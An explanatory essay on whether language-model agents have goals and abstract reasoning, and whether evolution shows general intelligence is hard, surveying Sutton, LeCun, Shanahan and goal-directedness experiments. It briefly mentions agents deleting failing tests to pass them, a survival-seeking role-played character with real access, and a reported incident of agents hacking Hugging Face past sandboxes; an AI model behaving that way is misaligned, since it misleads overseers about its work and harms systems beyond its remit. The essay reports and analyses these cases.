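# Goals and abstract reasoning in current AI, and evolution as a measure of how hard general intelligence is

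## What the arguments claim and the ideas they rest on

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, about as well as people do. Researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) already has it, will have it soon, or still lacks something basic. Much of the sceptical case depends on two claims.

Sceptics make two claims. The first is that current AI systems lack something that human intelligence has, and they most often name high-level goals and abstract reasoning. A high-level goal is a lasting aim from which a system derives smaller aims and by which it judges its results. Abstract reasoning means finding the rule behind particular cases and applying it to cases that look different. The second claim is that evolution's long search shows how hard it is to build whatever is missing. Nervous systems existed for hundreds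 of millions of years before one species began to do mathematics, so sceptics argue that engineers should not expect to succeed in a few decades.

Either claim could be true without the other. Machines might lack goals because of a problem that a programmer could fix in a month, and something that was hard to evolve might now be easy for computers. Sceptics who expect a long wait for general AI need both claims to be true.

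### From predicting text to acting

The disputed systems are built on large language models. A large language model is a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further afterwards. Critics often focus on one stage of training while defenders reply about another, so it helps to distinguish the stages.

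Training starts from random weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes text collections that often run to trillions of tokens; SmolLM3, one of its examples, was trained on 11.2 trillion. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing a printed exam.

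Further training makes the model useful. The practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) divides this training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of good responses to imitate. Preference tuning adjusts it towards responses that people prefer, often using a second model to predict those preferences. Reinforcement learning lets the model try actions and adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. In the variant that Verma covers, a program decides the reward, for example by checking whether the answer to a maths problem matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests.

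That last method changes the goal of training. Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, tried it on office software, where success means sending the right request with the right fields filled in. On a page-creation task, a small model working from instructions alone earned an average reward of 0.35 out of 1. Reinforcement learning in the same software raised the average to 1.00. The demonstration is small, and the researchers wrote the checking programs by hand, which they warn does not scale beyond a handful of functions. Still, "it only predicts the next word" describes pretraining, and does not fully describe a model that was later trained to complete tasks.

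Verma argues that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's existing abilities but doesn't create new ones, in a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". The argument is based on runs that used one or a few graphics processors, which is thin evidence about the largest models. Even so, most of the recent improvement may come from work done after pretraining. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news story from February 2026, the International AI Safety Report found that developers were increasingly seeking gains after pretraining, while performance stayed uneven.

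The final stage is use. The textbook defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is the software that passes observations to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a faulty program. The harness passes the request and the relevant files to the model, the model produces a command, and the harness runs it and returns the error message. This loop repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out. The weights usually stay fixed throughout, so any new information the agent gains is kept in its current input text or its stored notes.

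The critics attack different parts of this. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to pretraining. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this is not a goal, because predicting tokens does not influence them. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objected that the weights never change while the model is in use, so the system never learns from what happens to it. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that humans do most of the solving before the machine starts, because they supply the well-structured problems, the architecture and the training data.

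### Three definitions, three verdicts

These complaints can't settle anything without a definition of intelligence. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (2007) defined it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He thought that intelligence came in kinds and degrees, and that whether a given machine is intelligent was not a yes-or-no question.

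Sutton argues from this definition that a system without goals is not intelligent. But the definition does not settle what counts as a goal, or whether a thermostat has one. Sutton raised this problem in a 2016 essay, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*. His answer, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. By that standard, an agent that keeps revising a program until it passes its tests plausibly has a goal.

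McCarthy's definition also doesn't specify whose goals the goals must be. A reader commenting on the essay *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* pointed out that they need not be the agent's own, since "an intelligent servant is quite conceivable", and that seems right. Anyone who requires a machine to have goals of its own is adding to McCarthy's definition and needs to justify the addition.

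The second definition emphasizes breadth. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed definitions from psychology and reduced them to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their framework, the agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment returns observations and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. Their example is a game in which two coins fall and the agent guesses how many will show heads, earning 1 for a correct guess. With fair coins, always guessing "one" earns 0.5 a round on average, the best possible. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, an agent that keeps count will switch to "two" and earn 0.81 a round on average, while one that keeps guessing "one" earns 0.18. An agent that scores well across many such environments has to find out what each one rewards.

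The full measure adds up performance over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, provided that the total reward stays bounded:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more. An environment that needs a program ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that this definition cannot be used directly to test a real system.

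Two features of Legg and Hutter's definition bear on the sceptics' case. The goal comes from outside, as when a trainer teaches a dog a trick with treats, and the formula does not include abstract reasoning. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the *effect* of capacities such as planning and abstract thought, whatever those capacities turn out to be. They were unimpressed by the psychologist Lewis Terman's definition, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", because it leaves abstract thinking undefined. On their account, a machine without abstract reasoning should fail at some tasks, and critics can show that it lacks abstract reasoning by finding those failures. A machine that succeeded at every task by other means would not score any lower.

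The third definition, from the AI researcher François Chollet, measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so skills that took an enormous amount of training count for less.

Whether artificial general intelligence has arrived depends a good deal on how it is defined. In September 2026 Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, asked several researchers whether it had. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that it came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could be asked to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of research on general intelligence, held that a truly intelligent system would not need to learn from the whole internet. Both can be right about the machines, because Agüera y Arcas was judging their breadth and Bach their efficiency.

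### Natural selection as a search

Evolution enters the argument because it is the only process known to have produced human intelligence. It requires variation, a test and retention: copies of an organism differ slightly, some leave more copies than others, and their offspring inherit the traits responsible. *Pan-Evo*, a review of how information evolves, treats it as nearly a truism that heritable variants become more numerous when they are better at turning resources into copies.

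Evolution is powerful because it keeps partial successes. *Biological constraints as norms in evolution* recounts the biologist Richard Dawkins's illustration of this. A computer starts from random letters, copies them with occasional errors, keeps the copy closest to a target phrase, and then copies that one. A phrase of 28 characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space, is one of about 10^40 possibilities. Random typing would essentially never find it, but the program needs only a minute fraction of that number of tries. Natural selection keeps whatever helps an organism leave descendants where it happens to live, without a target phrase to match.

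Mathematically, natural selection is a form of optimisation, a search for high values of some quantity. *Information-Geometric Optimization with Natural Selection* (Otwinowski, LaMont and Nourmohammad, 2020) describes a population climbing a landscape in which height stands for reproductive success, gaining fitness as it loses diversity. Evolutionary algorithms, which imitate this process on computers, don't use derivatives. They try variants without calculating which small change would help. The standard way to train a neural network calculates this for every weight at every step, so a trial in evolution and a step in training are very different units of effort.

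They also pursue different quantities. Legg and Hutter remark that if the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom cite some 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms alive today, against 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 people. Intelligence only sometimes helps an organism reproduce. A better brain uses more energy and often takes longer to mature, and in a deadly environment the organism may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much of natural selection also goes into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Treating the whole history of life as an attempt to build a mind therefore overstates how much selection was needed to produce one.

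Estimates of the computing required are given in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Rates of computing are given in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A fruit fly, for example, has about 10^5 neurons. Shulman and Bostrom give about 1,000 FLOP/s for simulating one neuron with a very simple model, so the whole brain needs 10^8 FLOP/s, or nearly 10^13 FLOP for a day of the fly's life. A model that is faithful to the neuron's electrical behaviour needs 1,200,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which raises the total for the same day to about 10^16 FLOP, an increase of three orders of magnitude, or roughly 1,000 times.

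### The combined argument and its reverse

Philosophers and roboticists first used evolution to argue for optimism about AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a comparison with flight, where birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flying was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. The argument was that if a blind process produced intelligence, people who know what they are looking for should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom set this reasoning out in steps and identified the weak step as the inference from "evolution did it" to "it was not hard for evolution". The sceptical argument draws on the same history but requires separate premises.

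| | Premise | Where the test comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General intelligence requires high-level goals and abstract reasoning. | *The argument that language models have no goals of their own*; *Whether language models reason abstractly or match patterns* |
| 2 | Systems built on language models have no high-level goals of their own. | *The argument that language models have no goals of their own*; *How goal-directed behaviour is measured and what the tests found* |
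| 3 | These systems do not reason abstractly. | *Whether language models reason abstractly or match patterns*; *Puzzles and games that must be worked out without instructions* |
| 4 | Evolution needed an enormous search, and perhaps great luck, to produce these capacities. | *How much computation evolution used, and how AI training compares*; *Whether the evolution of intelligence was a matter of luck* |
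| 5 | The size of that search is a fair guide to the difficulty for engineers. | *What the order and pace of evolution suggest about difficulty*; *What evolution stored in the genome and what a model takes from human text* |
| 6 | Developers can neither match the search nor find a way around it. | *How much computation evolution used, and how AI training compares*; *What evolution stored in the genome and what a model takes from human text* |
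| | **Conclusion:** general intelligence in machines is far off. | |

The first three premises, if true, establish only that today's systems fall short. The pessimism about when general intelligence will arrive comes entirely from evolution. The premise that evolution's effort is a fair guide to the difficulty assumes more than it appears to, since engineers can copy finished designs, don't have to build an immune system, and can train systems on text written by people, who are already products of evolution.

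The same history also supports a nearly opposite argument:

1. Evolution spent most of its time on bodies, senses, movement and learning from experience. Abstract thought came late and, by evolutionary standards, quickly.
2. A capacity that appears quickly once its foundations are in place was easy to add to them.
3. What was easy for evolution to add should be easy for engineers to add.

On this reading, abstract reasoning is the easy part of general intelligence, and the hard part is what people share with other animals. *What the order and pace of evolution suggest about difficulty* covers the first two steps, and *What evolution stored in the genome and what a model takes from human text* covers the third.

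The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. One estimates how hard it is to develop general intelligence as a whole, and the other estimates only how hard the last stage is, which could be easy even if the earlier stages were hard. They do disagree about abstract reasoning, which the sceptical argument lists among the hard parts.

The reverse argument does not necessarily favour language models. Sutton accepts a version of it, saying in the interview with Patel that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to human intelligence, with language "just a small veneer on the surface". When Patel remarked that AI systems can solve difficult maths problems but lack the continual learning that every mammal has, Sutton called this Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find hard is often easy for machines, and vice versa. On this view, language models have the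 surface layer but lack the abilities that a squirrel has. The late arrival of abstract thought shows that it was easy to add to an ape, but a network that starts as random numbers does not have an ape's abilities to build on. We cannot tell from the fossil record whether human text can supply them.

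## The argument that language models have no goals of their own

The word "goal" has at least four meanings in this debate, and the two sides often use different ones. Suppose a developer tells an agent to fix a bug in a program.

The *training objective* is the quantity that the training program increased by adjusting the weights. In pretraining, that was the probability of the actual next token, and in later reinforcement learning it may have been the share of tests passed. When the developer types the instruction, training is over and nothing is calculating this quantity.

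The *prompted goal* is what the developer asked for, in this case a working program. It is part of the model's input text and lasts only as long as the session, unless the harness stores it.

A *trained tendency* is a disposition that training left in the weights and that shows up under many different prompts. A model that was rewarded in training whenever tests passed may keep trying to make tests pass, even by deleting a failing test that the developer did not ask it to delete.

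A *self-set aim* is one that nobody supplied. In a weak sense, agents routinely have such aims. An agent repairing a fault may write a short script to reproduce it because that helps with the repair, even though the developer never mentioned a script. In the strong sense, the agent would pursue something other than the repair, for reasons that came from neither the instruction nor what training rewarded.

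Sceptics who say that language models have no goals "of their own" usually mean goals that the models set for themselves, in the strong sense. But the definition of a high-level goal doesn't require the system to have chosen it, so a prompted goal can serve as one for as long as it lasts.

### Sutton's argument and Patel's replies

Sutton's case in the September 2025 interview with Patel goes roughly like this:

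1. A goal concerns the state of the world. Predicting text does not change the world, so it is not a goal.
2. Without a goal, no output is right or wrong.
3. Without right and wrong, a system has nothing to learn from while it is in use.
4. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, so a system like this is not intelligent.

Pretraining does have right answers, the tokens that actually came next, but Sutton's defense of the second step is that these exist only during training. When the model later talks to someone, in his view, nothing that follows shows whether it said the right thing. He used the same point against the idea that pretraining gives a model useful prior knowledge on which later learning can build. He argued that prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and that without a goal there is no truth to guess at.

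He contrasted this with reinforcement learning, where the goal supplies a signal at every step. Patel asked how that could work for someone founding a company, who may wait ten years for the payoff. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, a method he developed, in which the system learns to predict its eventual reward and then learns from changes in its own prediction:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

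V(s) is the future reward the system predicts from its present situation, V(s′) is its prediction one step later, r is any reward received in between, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, captures a piece, and now estimates it at 0.7. The game isn't over, so r is 0. With γ set to 1, δ is 0.2, and the program becomes more likely to make that kind of move again. The founder who signs up a first customer learns in the same way. Without a reward to predict, V would have no meaning and the method could not start.

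The first of Patel's two main replies was that models already learn within a conversation. A model working on a maths problem will try one approach, write that it has made a conceptual mistake, and start again with another. Sutton did not accept this as learning, because a surprise does not change the system itself. Patel suggested that predicting the next token is the same as predicting what happens and adjusting to surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, and that a model of the world would have to predict how the world responds.

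That distinction works well for a chatbot but poorly for the agent repairing a program. The harness runs the agent's command and adds the resulting error message to the same stream of text. If the message isn't the one the agent's last edit should have produced, the agent changes its next command. Khurram Javed, who co-founded a company with Sutton in 2026, answered this point in their interview with Sequoia Capital by saying that the model is only applying something it learned earlier, which is how to respond when its input changes. That is a fair reply, and the weights do stay the same. But the third step assumes that nothing counts as right or wrong while the model is in use, and a failing test is a good sign that something is wrong.

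The second reply concerned reinforcement learning after pretraining. A model had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Patel said it seemed to have the goal of getting maths problems right. Sutton partly agreed, saying that in mathematics systems can have the goal of finding a proof and are "in some way given that goal". He still thought mathematics was a special case, because a machine can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn those of an action in the physical world.

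Sutton's concession applies more widely than he took it to. The difference he described is in how a system finds out what its actions lead to, which does not affect whether it has a goal. If a proof checker is enough to give a system the goal of proving a theorem, a set of tests should be enough to give one the goal of repairing a program. The argument is left with only the claim that the pretraining objective does not count as a goal, which seems correct. That claim does not rule out prompted goals, and it has little bearing on trained tendencies.

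### Sutton's position in 2026

Sutton has since narrowed his claim about goals and strengthened his claim about learning. In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded speech from 2026, he described discovery as trying many things, evaluating them and keeping those that work. He argued that a generator trained only on examples can produce variety, because each token is chosen partly by chance, but cannot evaluate the results while it runs. His examples of systems that do make discoveries included the Go program AlphaGo; AlphaProof, which searches for mathematical proofs; and Claude Code, a programming agent built on a language model. He added that developers had extended some language models beyond what he was criticising. In *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, The Decoder also interprets his criticism as aimed at models that do not evaluate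 their own output in use.

So the repair agent now meets Sutton's criterion. He also doesn't require it to have invented its goal. He ends the speech with an appeal to share human goals with AI scientists, and says there that full autonomy will come only when a system has an explicit goal that someone has *provided*.

Sutton has set further requirements in other talks. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May, he said that an intelligent agent must be able to tell itself that it is doing well and must set its own sub-problems, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He showed a video of a baby going from toy to toy, trying to make a sound happen again. 金 (2026) reported in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, a July interview, that Sutton thinks babies move on when they notice that a toy has stopped teaching them anything,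 and that he would like to give machines an internal reward for making progress in learning. That reward would be a source of self-set aims, although the designer would still have built in the desire to learn. Sutton also said in the interview that the arrival of agents was letting the field return to learning from experience, after years of what he regarded as a detour through human data.

Sutton's main complaint is still that the weights are frozen. *图灵奖得主萨顿清华开炮* (黄, 2026) reports that at Tsinghua University in Beijing on 3 December, he called large models "learned" rather than "learning" machines and defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals *by adapting behaviour*. McCarthy's definition, which Sutton had quoted to Patel, does not require adaptation. Under the stricter definition, a network that stops learning may not be intelligent however well it pursues a goal, so the argument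 about goals is no longer needed.

Javed told Sequoia Capital that he had no quarrel with pretraining or with further training after it, and that the big disagreement was over letting models learn once people are using them. He knew of a partial exception: the coding tool Cursor updates the weights of its autocomplete model, but in batches of data from many users, and no single user can teach a private copy. Javed said that doing better would take new algorithms, because updating a whole network on one example tends to damage what it has already learned. Sutton's student Kris De Asis said at Tsinghua that a method that learns from each piece of data once and then discards it had matched a standard method with about 1/140 of the computation. According to 黄, the tests were some video games and simulated robots, which are very different from a language model.

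### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The test for goals that Sutton borrowed from Daniel Dennett in 2016 is part of a broader theory, which Dennett set out in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguished several ways to predict what a system will do. We can use its physics or its design, or we can assume that it has certain beliefs and goals and work out what it would be sensible for it to do. Someone playing against a chess computer, for example, assumes that it is trying to win and looks for its best move, rather than predicting the move from the computer's voltages. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted in this way really does have beliefs and goals, and there is no further fact to discover.

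In Sutton's version, as Matuschak summarises it, whether a system has a goal can depend on the observer. A resident does best to think of a thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at 20 degrees, while a technician repairing it needs to think about the wiring. According to mkschleg's notes, Sutton returned to the idea in a 2020 paper (*sutton2020john*).

The repair agent passes this test easily. Anyone who knows the instruction can predict that the agent will read the error message, look for the file responsible, edit it, run the tests, and try something else if they fail. If the instruction is changed to "write documentation for this program", a different set of predictions comes true. No one could make either set of predictions by inspecting the model's billions of weights.

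Sutton's 2025 position is more or less consistent with this for a base model, since assuming that it wants to change anything does little to help predict its output. But he says without qualification that large language models have no goals, and by his own earlier test many agents built on them do have goals.

He might reply that usefulness to an observer is not enough, and that the system itself must have a standard for judging its results. That fits his "reward hypothesis", which The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* describes as the view that every goal comes down to maximising a single numerical reward. An agent in use usually receives no such number. But this reply would also exclude systems that do have goals. In the interview with Patel, Sutton admired how the chess program AlphaZero, "content and patient", gives up pieces for a long-term advantage. AlphaZero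 is surely trying to win, though its weights do not change during a match either, and a thermostat does not learn at all. Sutton's examples therefore show that a system can have a goal without learning in use. His two positions are compatible if the denial covers only models trained to imitate text, as he put it in the 2026 speech.

I don't think it matters much that even a thermostat has a goal by Dennett's test, which is the usual complaint about it. The thermostat's goal explains one simple behaviour, and an engineer who knows the wiring can explain that behaviour without it. A more serious difficulty is that past behaviour may fit several goals equally well. "Repair the program" and "make the tests pass" lead to the same predictions until deleting a test is easier than fixing the fault. An observer who has picked the wrong goal will then predict the wrong behaviour, just when the difference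 matters. Experiments on goal-directedness, meaning how fully a system uses its abilities in pursuit of a given goal, are one way to do more than guess at what a system's goals are.

### Characters that have goals

Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist, accepts that people will describe chatbots in terms of goals. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argue that the model plays characters. Its training text is full of people who want things, and a prompt that sets up a helpful assistant leads it to produce what such an assistant would plausibly say. On this view, the assistant's goals are those of a fictional character, like Macbeth's ambitions.

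The best illustration of this argument is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model that says it has thought of an object may not have settled on one. If the user asks for the final answer several times from the same point in the game, the model may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier answers. On this account, many characters are possible for the model at first, and the conversation gradually narrows them down. Its aims could be similarly unsettled.

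This is mainly an argument against the model having lasting goals of its own. It doesn't count against prompted goals, since a prompt is what gets the model to play a character with those goals. How far it applies to trained tendencies depends on how much later training has narrowed the range of characters the model plays. A base model will play almost any character, while a model that has had extensive further training returns to much the same one in session after session. At some point, a character that the model always plays becomes hard to distinguish from a personality of its own.

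The theatrical comparison also fails once the model's actions have real effects. A model playing a programmer really does repair the program, unlike an actor playing a surgeon, who only pretends to operate. Shanahan and his colleagues likewise argue that a chatbot playing a character bent on survival could do as much damage as one that really wanted to survive, if it had access to email or a bank account.

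### Planning towards an objective

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that language models have no mechanism for pursuing goals. Dina (2026) writes in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to build an alternative at his own company, AMI Labs, with a reported $1 billion in initial funding.

The alternative depends on a world model, which takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. As LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, explain, a system with such a model can start from a desired state and search for actions that lead to it. In symbols, it looks for actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

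C(s_T, g), where s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t)

Here f is the world model, s_t is the state at step t, g is the desired state, and C measures how far the predicted final state is from g. The goal appears explicitly in the calculation, and changing g changes the plan without any new training. LeCun objects that a "pure" language model does no such search and instead produces one token after another. He acknowledges that some systems now generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he calls this a very primitive form of search and no longer counts these systems as pure language models.

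LeCun expects AI systems to work like a staff of research assistants, with people deciding what they work on, and he is not asking for machines that set their own goals. He argues that a language model cannot turn a goal given in a prompt into a plan for a situation unlike those in its training.

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He also said that language models do very well at programming and mathematics. According to Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, LeCun explains this exception by saying that reasoning in those two fields consists more or less of manipulating symbols.

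The repair agent falls within the exception. It also has a substitute for the world model, because it can try an edit, see what happens and undo it. Trial and error works when attempts are quick and reversible, but it would be a dangerous way to learn to drive. LeCun's argument is therefore much stronger against robots than against software agents, and using it to show that language models cannot pursue goals at all leaves out the exception he concedes.

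In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that agents in such incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed-off environments meant to contain them. He may well be right that the agents had no aims beyond their assignment. But in a debate that The Decoder covered, he had dismissed fears of AI systems developing their own goals partly on the grounds that language models cannot really plan. Breaking into another company's systems takes a series of steps, each chosen to make a later one possible. Even if that isn't planning, it is close enough that this part of his argument is no longer very reassuring.

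### Goals that come from staying alive

The most demanding view of goals comes from biology. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman set it out in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), which argues that general intelligence in machines has fundamental limits. An organism constantly makes and repairs its own parts, and those parts keep the process going. If the process stops, the organism dies. Some things are therefore good or bad *for the organism*, whatever an observer thinks. Sugar, for example, is good for a bacterium and poison is bad. Roli and his colleagues hold that real goals begin with things being good or bad for an organism in this way.

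They connect this with the ability to improvise. An affordance is a use that a creature, given its needs and abilities, can make of something around it, such as sheltering in a hollow tree. They argue that nobody can list all of an object's affordances in advance, and that organisms discover new ones because their survival may depend on it. A program's designers define the possibilities it works within and decide what counts as success.

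The argument is clearly strong in the case of the repair agent. If the program stays broken, the developer has to deal with it, and nothing happens to the agent. The agent has a goal from its prompt and probably some tendencies from training, and the biologists can accept both. They deny that it has self-set aims in the strong sense, and the example gives no reason to think it does.

It is hard to infer a limit on intelligence from this. Organisms acquired goals by having to stay alive, but this need not be the only way to acquire them. People also do much of their most impressive thinking about things that make no difference to their survival. A mathematician may spend years on a theorem with no practical use, and a hunger striker pursues a goal at the expense of staying alive. The biologists can reply that such goals grew out of older ones that did serve survival. That may be true, but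 it would mean that a goal can guide intelligent behaviour even when it no longer serves survival, and it is not clear why a goal supplied by a developer could not do so too.

One could also build an agent that had to earn the money for its own computing time and shut down when the money ran out, so that it had something to lose. Roli and his colleagues could answer that it still would not produce its own parts, as a cell does. But a bacterium produces its own parts and cannot repair a program, so this ability is not enough for general intelligence. If it is nevertheless essential, agents that lack it should fail at particular tasks. The affordance argument suggests testing them on long, open-ended assignments in which they have to notice opportunities that nobody described and keep to their purpose when no one is checking.

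## How goal-directed behaviour is measured and what the tests found

To measure goal-directedness, researchers have to find out what an agent can do and then see how much of that ability it uses when a larger task requires it. Suppose an agent repairing a program stops after one attempt and reports failure. The fault may have been too hard for it to find, or it may have been able to find the fault but stopped looking too soon. Both would be recorded as the same failure, but only the second explanation concerns how the agent pursues a goal.

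Success is easier to interpret, at least on long tasks. An agent that finishes a long task must have applied its abilities to the goal, because random actions would almost never achieve it. But the agent may not have used its full ability.

### Comparing what an agent does with what it could do

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a formula:

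GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return for the agent's abilities − random return)

A return is the agent's average score on the task. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Towers built from randomly picked pairs average 14 centimetres. The agent measures blocks well enough to average 18, but its towers average 17, so its goal-directedness is (17 − 14) / (18 − 14), or 0.75. A goal-directedness of 1 means the agent uses all of its relevant ability, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A second agent is worse at measuring and could average only 16. If it does average 16, its goal-directedness is 1, even though its towers are shorter than the first agent's.

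The hard part is finding the best return an agent's abilities allow. Everitt and colleagues estimated it by splitting each task into separate skills. The tower task depends on judging the height of a block, so they had each model do only that and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors of the same size to the blocks' true heights and picked the two that looked tallest. The average true height of those pairs over 10,000 rounds is what the model should reach in the full task if it measures as carefully as it did when measuring was its only job.

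The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and a typical measurement was off by 10%. Averaging repeated measurements partly cancels the errors, so four measurements of a 9-centimetre block cut the typical error from 0.9 centimetres to 0.45. The models were told in their instructions that repeated measurements would help.

There were four main tasks. One was the two-block tower. Another gave the models the heights and asked them to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible, which takes thought but no measuring. The third also required them to build the towers, move by move. At each move there was a one-in-five chance that the environment would do something random instead, and the same chance that it would insert an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The last combined all of this but withheld the heights, so the models had to measure, plan and build.

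In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They did 30 runs of each task and each separate skill for three, four and five blocks. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies, and all eight models they tested have long been superseded. The scores are therefore no guide to current agents, but the kind of failure is still interesting.

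Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task, and most built worse towers than they could have. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and went ahead without doing so. Two of its readings, 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres, differed by much less than the typical error, so they could not establish which block was taller.

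Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and their shortfall on the measuring tasks may have been due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the design. In a test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an instruction to "really go for it" improved its towers slightly, and a remark that the answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below its ability.

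The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly on a separate test of persistence, in which a 15-block tower kept collapsing and the model could rebuild it or give up. This is some evidence that goal-directedness is a lasting property of a model, though eight models in one toy environment aren't enough to establish it.

The formula's upper limit is a problem because it relies on an estimate of the model's ability taken from its behaviour on small jobs. A model that is careless on small jobs as well as large ones will appear to have little ability and may get a high score. Everitt and colleagues assume that small jobs demand less goal-directedness than large ones. This is plausible, but it means the score really measures how much effort falls off as a job gets bigger.

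They also point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once may be following that training, much as an animal saves energy while it looks for food. In that case the model has two conflicting goals and the formula counts only the one in the prompt, so a score of 0.75 doesn't show that the model's goals are weak.

### Reading a goal from inside a model

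An agent that takes a wrong turn may have stopped pursuing its goal or be mistaken about where the goal is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried to tell these apart by examining activity inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download.

The model received a text map of a square grid showing the walls, its own position and a goal square, and it moved one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from completely open to maze-like. The researchers compared each step with the shortest route. On open grids every step was correct, while in the densest mazes only 67% were. Accuracy also fell as the grids got larger, from 97% on the smallest to 79% on the largest.

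The researchers then changed the grids without making them harder, by mirroring them, rotating them, flipping them along the diagonal, and swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes affected performance significantly. An agent that simply tended to move right and down would have done much worse on some of these grids, so the result is good evidence that the goal's position guided the tested agent's behaviour.

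The most revealing tests involved a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and then reached the goal, so it could pursue a smaller aim for the sake of a larger one. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, a trained tendency was competing with the prompted goal, but only weakly, since the agent still reached the goal in about 99% of the runs with a key and no door.

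The researchers used probes, small networks trained to extract a particular fact from a larger network's internal activity. Their main probe took the activity just before the model began to reason, along with the coordinates of a square, and predicted what was in that square. It was right about 70% of the time. Its best guess at the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls. The model seems to have had a rough map of its own position and the goal's.

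On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map that the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, 87% of all the agent's moves were right on the real grid and only 82.5% on the recovered map, so the recovered map is not an exact picture of whatever the agent was acting on. This is a reason for some caution about their conclusion.

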